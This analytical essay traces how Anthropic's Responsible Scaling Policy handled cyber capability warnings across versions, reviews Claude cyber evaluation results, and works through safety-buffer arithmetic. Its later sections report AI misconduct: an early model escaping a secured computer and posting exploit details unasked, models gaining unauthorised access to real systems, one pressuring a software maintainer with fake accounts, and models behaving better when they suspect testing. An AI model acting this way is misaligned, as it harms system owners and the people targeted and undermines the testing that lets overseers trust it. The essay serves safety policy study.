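Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has never had a cyber capability threshold like OpenAI's High or Google's Cyber Uplift Level 1. It has always had rules about when to examine a model more closely, and the 2023 versions were at least as exact as any OpenAI or Google wrote later. But Anthropic wrote the rules mainly for biological weapons and for models that act on their own.

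| Version | When Anthropic looks again | What it must do | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | At every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Run warning-sign tests, and pause training if they trigger before safeguards are ready | Tests still to be written |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | At a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements | Show that the model is far enough below each threshold | Under investigation, no threshold |
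| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Every three to six months, and when it releases a "significantly more capable" model | Publish a Risk Report or a separate analysis | Not listed |

### Warning signs and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic built the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of precautions that get stricter as models become more dangerous. It put its models of the time, such as Claude 2, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to test for "warning signs" of ASL-3 so that it would notice them before a model needed ASL-3 precautions.

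Anthropic designed these tests to trigger at "slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". Staff would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning and the danger level.

The buffer was deliberately larger than the testing interval. A model that fell just short of the warning level in one round might gain almost a factor of four by the next and set off the warning. It would still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level, so training could continue while staff finished the tests. Google's first framework, which came eight months later, had no such margin because its buffer and testing interval were both a factor of six.

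If a test gave a warning before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious or the model was close to ASL-3. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write new tests and update the policy before it resumed training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, staff would lock down its weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the alert threshold after a false alarm, and the company had to record it in the policy, whereas Google can now make such a change without announcing it.

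Anthropic spelled out tests only for autonomy. These were five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the warning if it passed at least half the tasks. Three of the five called for skills that attackers use: setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal access keys, writing a program that spreads across poorly secured machines, and breaking into a web service through its database. Passing only these three would have given a model a score of 60 per cent, so hacking ability could have triggered a closer look. But the tests measured whether a model could survive on its own, not how much it would help a human attacker.

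Anthropic used the 50 per cent score in two ways. In one passage, it defined any model that reached the score as ASL-3. In another, it described the score as deliberately low, to provide the buffer. Two commenters argued about this under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the next version. One explained that "we" had sometimes called such a score a "yellow line", apparently meaning a line some way before the real danger. The other replied that under the original policy a model with that score was ASL-3, with no room for judgement. The text supports both readings, but a model that reaches the score needs more testing under the "yellow line" reading and safeguards under the ASL-3 reading.

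For cyberattacks by people, Anthropic had only a plan to identify the most worrying kinds of attack, decide which model abilities would raise the risk too far, and then look for measurable signs that a model had those abilities or soon would. It intended to do this for both cyber and CBRN weapons, but started with biology. Experts had to test an ASL-3 model for catastrophic cyber misuse before its release, but that test came after the warning stage.

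### From a warning score to a burden of proof

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the prescribed tests and the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained in its changelog that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered far too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also considered the science of testing too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Anthropic acknowledged that, in one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had instead relied on observation and rough predictions.

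The new procedure had two stages. Staff began with a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. In version 2.2, Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

- It had improved on automated tests in risk-relevant areas by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring.
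- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no way of measuring their effect.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order full testing. If neither condition applied and the officer did not order full testing, the model needed no further tests.

Anthropic judged the fourfold increase in effective compute by model performance. If a new model performed as well as the old one would have with five times the training computation, it had five times the effective compute, even if most of the gain came from better methods. Staff compared each model with the last fully tested one, so small increases added up. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.7 would together multiply it by almost five, enough to require full testing.

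This check was not designed to detect hacking ability, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute on data relevant to its formal thresholds, such as coding and science, and had no formal threshold for cyber. Models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at coding, so the check would probably have detected a large jump, but it might have missed an improvement that came only from training on security work.

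Anthropic gave a notably more capable model a comprehensive assessment, which it hoped to finish within about a month. The company had to make a case that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. Staff had to map the most likely and most serious ways of misusing the model, and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to try to draw out those skills as a realistic attacker might, using versions of the model without safety training. In place of the buffer, they had to forecast informally whether further training or better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round.

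If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In 2023, staff could treat a model as safe enough until a test triggered a warning, but now they had to show that it was far enough from danger. This was arguably more protective than a fixed warning score, because a faulty test or one that had become too easy would count against the model rather than in its favour. In practice, Anthropic says it put safeguards in place as a precaution when it was unsure whether models had passed a threshold. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

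A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected to version 2 being "this dependent on figuring things out on the fly" and asked why the ability to self-replicate no longer led to ASL-3. Anthropic had changed that ability from a threshold to a checkpoint, so reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically bring stricter safeguards.

By 2025, Anthropic had defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. By the time a model reached it, the company would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update on its progress, and start testing for the full AI research thresholds. This checkpoint was the closest thing in version 2 to Google's alert threshold, but there was no equivalent for cyber.

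### A warning without a threshold

In versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its rules, both from 2025, Anthropic set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research. "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed significant investigation. Anthropic defined it as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. These overlap heavily with the capabilities OpenAI rates High and Critical.

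Anthropic said it did not set a threshold because it was unsure whether a model with these abilities would need ASL-3 safeguards. By the time such a model existed, there might be evidence that it did not need them, for example because defenders were using the same abilities. This doubt was reasonable, since a model that finds a flaw in a browser helps the browser's developers as well as attackers, whereas the ability to build a biological weapon has no comparable defensive use.

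The listing did create some duties. Anthropic committed to:

- consult cyber experts on how models could both increase and reduce the threat
- test models before or after release, including with specialised evaluations
- document notable results alongside its Capability Reports, the records of its comprehensive assessments
- consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills, or releasing them in stages

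It also hoped to publish updates about every six months.

None of these duties depended on a score. If a test in 2025 had shown that a Claude model could find and exploit unknown flaws in a popular browser, Anthropic would have had to document the result and consider limiting access. The policy would not have required it to delay the release, add safeguards, or treat the model as dangerous just because Anthropic could not rule that out. If Anthropic had been equally unsure about biological weapons, it would have had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards.

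A strong cyber result was therefore a warning that Anthropic might need to write a new threshold, not that a model was about to cross one. Anthropic said it would investigate in order to decide what threshold and safeguards to set in a future version of the policy. Testing after release can serve that purpose, since staff can learn about a danger from a model already in use, but it is too late for a warning meant to give the company time to build safeguards.

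### What version 3 did with cyber

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it set no cyber threshold and removed cyber from the list for investigation. GovAI noted that the company did not explain the removal, and suggested that Anthropic may now consider cyber risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

Anthropic's definition of catastrophe had also changed, which fits this suggestion. In 2023, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, which is close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A cyberattack on a power grid or the banking system could plausibly do that much damage. In version 3.0, Anthropic used the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so fewer cyberattacks would qualify.

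The latest version of Anthropic's rules appears to be 3.4, from July 2026. It has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. For example, if a model could help a well-resourced team create a novel biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it recommends that the industry go further and make success unlikely even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone to meet such a standard, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

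Cyber has no row in this table, so the policy contains neither a plan nor a recommendation for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are much better at reducing Anthropic's "prioritized risks" and no harder to implement, but better cyber safeguards at OpenAI or Google may not count.

Anthropic also replaced the preliminary and comprehensive assessments with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic describes the threats it considered, the test results and the safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report.

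Anthropic may have to publish a separate analysis of a new model between Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required one when Anthropic released a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report. Under a May 2026 refinement, Anthropic compares the new model with all those for which it has publicly analysed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. For a model in internal use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those already analysed.

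"Significantly more capable" in version 3 resembles "notably more capable" in version 2, but it has a different function. Under version 2, staff had to begin full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish an analysis when it releases a model it has already judged to be significantly more capable. Writing the analysis will normally involve tests, but Anthropic does not specify which ones or define "significantly" with a number.

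The revised comparison could also miss gradual improvement. Each new model that Anthropic analyses in a system card becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of moderate improvements might never include a step large enough to count as significant. The Risk Reports limit this problem because they come out on schedule whether or not a model has triggered anything.

A model that had improved mainly at hacking would probably not trigger the rule for internal models. It might qualify for a fuller look when Anthropic released it, but the rule seems to concern only the listed risks, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to assess how much the model helped attackers. Cyber ability could still come up indirectly, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is also better able to sabotage its developer's systems, which is part of the misalignment threshold. Anthropic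 can also choose to cover cyber in a Risk Report, since the listed threats are only a minimum.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Cyber capability does not trigger this requirement either. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, has also been able to request a review.

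### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic had already covered cyber in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, when it dropped the subject from its policy. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the law.

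The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework uses tiers to evaluate models' capabilities in these areas, but it did not define the cyber tiers there or give the test results that would move a model from one to the next. It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether a lower tier works as an early warning, like Google's alert threshold, or as a capability threshold with its own safeguards, like Google's Tracked Capability Levels.

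A cyber commitment in the compliance framework is harder to ignore than the 2025 listing was, because the framework has more legal force than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Under SB 53, as Anthropic summarised it, developers are publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks and face fines if they break them. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

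SB 53 may still be hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. If a company missed a warning in its own tests, probably only its staff would know.

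Having two documents also makes it harder to see what Anthropic has promised. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that each of its member companies had published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. After Anthropic's rewrite that month, its compliance framework still identified them as one, but its better-known policy no longer did.

Anthropic's later legislative proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, include cyber among four kinds of catastrophic risk that rules on testing large developers' models should address. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company cited its Mythos Preview model as evidence that cyber risk can be catastrophic, because the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws in every major operating system and browser.

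This makes it less likely that Anthropic left cyber out of its policy because it considers the danger small. It may instead have divided the work between the two documents. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most and deal with other legal requirements separately. That would explain why cyber is missing from the policy, but not why Anthropic gave no reason for removing it.

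### Were the old thresholds too ambiguous?

Critics of version 3 argue that Anthropic's commitments are weaker because they now depend so much on its own judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so "the central principle is trust". The same piece mentions an earlier post in which Mowshowitz argued that the move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 broke promises. The problem is not limited to Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' frameworks, found even before version 3 that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

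Fixed triggers make a missed commitment visible. The three-day delay that Anthropic admitted to in 2024 counted as a lapse only because the policy specified three months. Under the current rule, outsiders would find it very hard to show that Anthropic should have judged a model "significantly more capable" and did not.

GovAI was most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Its analysts thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and might give competitors an excuse to weaken their own rules. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because they preferred openness about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep. The old rules had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the required safeguards could be very costly.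 In later revisions, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause if it sees fit.

Anthropic replied that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave the example of biology, where its models now passed most of the tests staff could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity" and said its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

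*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends flexibility more generally. It concedes that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but argues that AI changes fast and rigid rules can soon become outdated. It says people should judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is bad.

Anthropic's reply is convincing about capability thresholds but less so about early warnings. If a model passes every quick test and nobody knows whether it is dangerous, the quick tests have served their purpose, which is to show that the model needs a slower, more expert examination. Anthropic could have kept the fourfold rule to decide when to start that examination, even if it could no longer say exactly when a model had crossed a threshold.

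The reply also rests on experience with biology. Anthropic never set a cyber threshold, so it cannot have found one too ambiguous in practice. Some cyber abilities are easier to confirm than biological ones, because an expert can test whether an exploit takes control of a browser and get a clear answer without a laboratory trial. OpenAI relied on such demonstrations when it rated Astra Critical, although it still had to judge how many hardened targets were enough.

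Anthropic could add cyber back to its policy without defining a full threshold, using the checkpoint for AI research in version 2 as a template. It could name an ability that comes before the most dangerous ones, such as completing a multi-stage attack on a defended test network without help, and commit to expert testing and faster work on safeguards once a model has that ability.

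## What did Claude's cyber tests signal, and what did Anthropic do?

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company could consider a strong cyber test result when making decisions about a model, but the policy didn't require it to act on one. The company's best-known dispute over a warning level was about a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Although that is a different ability, the dispute shows why a developer should decide what a warning score means before running the test.

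### The yellow-line dispute

Anthropic's 2023 autonomy score could be read as a warning or as the definition of ASL-3, and its 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus brought the two readings into conflict. Anthropic called passing half of a suite of five tasks a yellow line, the score at which it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the capability threshold, or red line. Anthropic did not believe the model had reached any yellow line, though it admitted that weak prompting and leftover refusals might have hidden some of the model's ability.

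*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accuses Anthropic of turning a formal threshold into a mere warning without amending its policy. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied in the comments that this was "just a difference in terminology". Anthropic admitted only that it had replaced the sample tasks without updating the policy, which it said was ambiguous on the point.

Another commenter largely settled the argument by comparing the documents. The policy set the red line at half of a broad class of tasks and listed five tasks as examples. The yellow line applied only to those five. So Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, and the critic withdrew the accusation.

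But the commenter also thought it was a bad yellow line, because the five tasks were supposedly as hard as the class of tasks that defined the red line. A model with a 50 per cent chance of passing each task would be right at the red line, yet half the time it would pass two or fewer of the five, and the test would give no warning. Anthropic may have intended its lenient scoring, which required only one success in ten attempts to pass a task, to provide the missing margin between the two lines.

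Claude 3 Opus scored too low for the choice between the two readings to affect its release. If it had passed three tasks, Anthropic would have had to make that choice after seeing the result. One outside reader, responding to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, guessed that yellow meant at least a factor of six in effective compute below red. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by publishing the warning score, the threshold it belonged to and the required response before testing the model, but it published none of these for cyber.

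### "Early warning" signs in 2025

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) described "early warning" signs of rapid progress in cybersecurity and biology. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of high-school hacking challenges to solving nearly all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved about a third of Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions, within five attempts, up from about 5 per cent for the company's best model a year earlier. Anthropic wrote additional challenges to check that the models had not seen the answers in training.

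The company also worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines. No model could complete an attack on them unaided. With Incalmo, a set of tools that let a model attack through simple instructions, Claude and other models carried out an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. This suggested that the models could already direct an attack but could not handle the technical details. Anthropic expected that better models might soon make such tools unnecessary, so completing a network attack without them would have been a good warning threshold.

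Anthropic concluded that its models were still below the thresholds at which it would consider them to pose a substantially higher risk to national security. It said that they were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold in biology, and that this had prompted it to invest more in security. It had no threshold for cyber, and said only that its tests let it give warning when the models became more autonomous.

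### From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Two months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported the first time a Claude model had solved a network challenge without help. Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges. Anthropic considered these challenges a key indicator of catastrophic risk.

The other tests included attacking web applications, breaking cryptography and exploiting insecure programs on a server. With up to 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 in web, 8 of 22 in cryptography and 5 of 9 on servers. It also did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three Incalmo ranges. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with the testing company Pattern Labs, found that Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when an attack failed.

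Anthropic gave thresholds alongside the results of its biology and autonomy tests, but gave only a rationale and a score for each cyber test. It concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", but a reader cannot tell what score would have led to a different conclusion.

| Model | Cybench result | How Anthropic counted | Anthropic's conclusion or response |
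|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | About a third | Solved within 5 attempts | "Early warning" signs |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 22 of 39 | Solved within 30 attempts | Not catastrophically risky |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 18 of 35 | Solved within 30 attempts | Incremental improvement |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 82% | Average success per attempt | Not catastrophically risky |
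| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 100% | Solved within 30 attempts | Cyber tests saturated |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100% | Average success per attempt, 35 challenges | Access restricted |

Changes in how results were counted make the trend hard to read. Opus 4.5's 82 per cent is an average over single attempts, while older models had as many as 30 tries, so it is a much stronger result than it looks beside their scores.

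Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says that the company's policy had no formal cyber threshold and that "as such" it ran only a subset of its cyber tests on Opus 4.1. It used the challenges that earlier models had not saturated, where scores could still rise meaningfully. Anthropic did no expert red-teaming in any area and arranged no new government testing before release, because it considered the model only a small improvement.

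That autumn, Anthropic reported a striking improvement on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also stressed the importance of running such tests many times.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic said it had not set a cyber threshold because no past cyberattack had met its policy's standard for a catastrophe, and it was very unsure whether one would. That standard was hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths in a single incident. Anthropic acknowledged that the danger might be changing. Criminals had used its models for extortion, and it had disrupted a spying campaign, probably state-sponsored, that was partly automated with AI. Anthropic said these real-world cases might lead it to reconsider its assessments and safeguards.

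Anthropic's finding for Opus 4.5 was almost identical to the one for Opus 4. In the new card, Anthropic again reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge unaided for the first time, although Opus 4 had already solved two. Anthropic may have meant a different challenge, but it seems to have reused the text. It still listed the Incalmo ranges, the most realistic test in the Opus 4 suite, among its key indicators but gave no results for them.

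By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and shown abilities that the tests did not capture, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic was left to decide for itself how to respond just as its tests stopped giving useful information.

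The contents of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 card, also from February, show that Anthropic used the same families of tests again. In April, Anthropic said it had found grading errors that counted successful Cybench attempts as failures, so some earlier scores had been too low. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the next card, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 89 per cent instead of 82. For an early warning, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes a model look weaker than it is.

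### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early training results gave the first sign that the model would have unusually strong general abilities. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February.

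The review did not reveal how risky the early versions were. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving those versions. In one behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher. The model did so by building an exploit that gave it broad internet access. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them, partly because its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers.

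For the cyber assessment, Anthropic relied less on capture-the-flag challenges and more on real software. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in all ten attempts, so the benchmark was now too easy and revealed little else. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must find a known flaw from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent with one attempt at each task, compared with 67 per cent for Opus 4.6.

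A test based on the Firefox browser showed a larger difference. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, to find and fix flaws in the browser, and Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned this work into a test of 250 trials. In each trial, the model started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and tried to take control of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which ran without the protection of the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably and used four different flaws across the trials, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably.

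In hindsight, those two successes by Opus 4.6 were a better warning than its perfect Cybench score, because they showed that the ability existed but was still rare. If Anthropic had set a warning threshold at any working browser exploit, it would have had a reason to prepare before Mythos Preview arrived.

The most serious finding was that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and often turn them into working exploits, with very little human direction.

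### A rule or a judgement?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a limited group of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

Anthropic monitored the partners for three kinds of use: prohibited uses such as building computer worms, risky uses such as exploit development, and common uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. It did not block any of these automatically, because defenders might need them. For future generally released models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block the prohibited uses and much or most of the risky ones.

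Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to restrict the release of Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy did require an analysis, because the model was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. The analysis covered chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, and found that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic considered the model low-risk under its policy but too dangerous to release to everyone, mainly because of its cyber skills. These judgements are compatible because the policy now uses "catastrophic" only for harms more extreme than most cyberattacks.

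Anthropic does not cite its Frontier Compliance Framework as a reason for the restriction, although the framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, which a large cyberattack could do. Anthropic says it acted on its test findings and the danger that attackers would use the same abilities, so the decision appears to have been a judgement outside any published rule.

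The previous version of the policy would not have required the restriction either, since it committed Anthropic only to consider limiting access. Anthropic's decision in April was stricter than any cyber rule it had written. But Anthropic does not have to decide the same way next time, for example if a competitor has just released a similar model.

### How outside testers saw the model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports Anthropic's view that the model was a real advance. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours.

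Mythos Preview finished that attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older model. A developer watching only the average could have underestimated the change, because an attacker needs just one success.

The model did not complete a second range, which simulated an industrial facility. It got stuck in the office-network part, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. However, the networks had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

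Anthropic also described results from unnamed outside testers, who found that an early version could complete a corporate network attack but not an industrial range. Because these results are so similar to AISI's, they may come from the same testers and should not count as independent confirmation.

Some observers thought the excitement was overdone because Mythos Preview had scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in some comparisons. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, attributed part of the disagreement to differences between two versions of the model. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which the Glasswing partners received, was much better at developing exploits, but many of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were too close to saturation to show the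 improvement.

Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. A developer that planned its safeguards around the trend would have expected this level of ability to exploit flaws in roughly November 2026, not April.

### From Fable 5 to the latest models

Anthropic restricted access to this class of model for nine weeks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it announced the general release of Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, so users can still get an answer, but without the stronger model's hacking ability. This protection depends on recognising which requests to redirect, whereas in April Anthropic had mainly relied on choosing who could use the model.

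Anthropic's other system cards from 2026 still have no cyber threshold. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks from its deployment remained low. That comparison is useful for the dangers the policy covers, but it would be less reassuring about cyber, because Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

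In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific cyber training and said its hacking skills probably came from general improvements. That origin does not make the skills less dangerous. Anthropic had also attributed the cyber gains of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 to general progress in coding and long tasks.

The company also learned about its models' cyber abilities from incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

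*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, when the institute replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may overstate how safely they would behave outside a test.

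## How large does the safety buffer need to be?

A safety buffer fails if a model can cross it between two assessments. A model just below the warning level may not be examined more closely until the next round of tests, so the buffer has to cover all the capability the model could gain by then, plus any that the last round failed to detect.

### The condition a buffer must meet

As an inequality, the condition is:

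T − W > G + E

- T is the capability threshold.
- W is the warning level, so T − W is the buffer.
- G, the gain, is the most that a model could improve between one assessment and the next.
- E, the error, is the most by which an assessment could understate the model's ability.

All four must be on the same scale. G depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. E includes measurement errors, such as bad luck on a small set of tasks or a program that marks correct answers as wrong. It also includes elicitation errors, which occur when testers use worse prompts or tools than an attacker would.

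Elicitation errors can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' performance on a software engineering benchmark using basic scaffolding and the best scaffolding that outside developers had built. In late 2024, the better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. A new model with basic scaffolding typically did not match the previous generation's best system, so a test with poor scaffolding could underestimate a model's capability by more than a generation of progress. The difference was smaller in the institute's most recent tests.

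Developers know about this problem. Google warns that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. OpenAI says if it cannot overcome sandbagging, it may use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. But nobody can be sure E is large enough. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it was not possible to put a true upper limit on a model's capabilities.

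A buffer that meets the condition gives a warning before the model becomes dangerous, but it may not leave enough time to build safeguards. The developer doesn't need a larger buffer if it stops training as soon as it gets the warning, but if it keeps training for four months while it builds safeguards, it has to add four months of improvement to the right-hand side of the condition.

### An example in effective compute

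Improvements in effective compute multiply, so on this scale the buffer is a ratio and the condition becomes T/W > G × E.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the company sets its warning level at 100. In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer like this one and planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model tested at 99 units falls just short of the warning level. By the next test it has reached 396 units, above the warning level but still below the danger level by a factor of about 1.5, so the company catches it in time.

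Now suppose the company also trains the model to use hacking tools, and this helps as much as doubling its effective compute. If the company's measure of compute misses this gain, staff still expect a model at 396 units, but it performs like one at 792. The total increase is eightfold, so the model passes the danger level before the second test and the buffer fails.

With these testing intervals, the buffer covers an uncounted gain of at most 1.5 times. To cover an uncounted doubling, the company would need a buffer of more than eightfold or would have to test before each threefold increase.

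Anthropic had two protections against such gains. It planned to test every three months even if compute had not increased fourfold, which limited how large the gains could become before it noticed them. It also defined its danger level, ASL-3, to include anything a model could do after further training and better tools that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The definition of T therefore included part of the allowance for error. If Anthropic later found that a released model could pass the warning tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

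Google's first framework left less room because the testing interval and the buffer were both sixfold. G alone could use up the whole buffer, so any allowance for error had to come from making the tests easy enough.

OpenAI's 2023 plan, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had the shortest interval between evaluations, a doubling of effective compute, but it did not define a safety buffer in terms of effective compute. A sixfold buffer would have left a threefold margin for error, twice the margin under Anthropic's rule.

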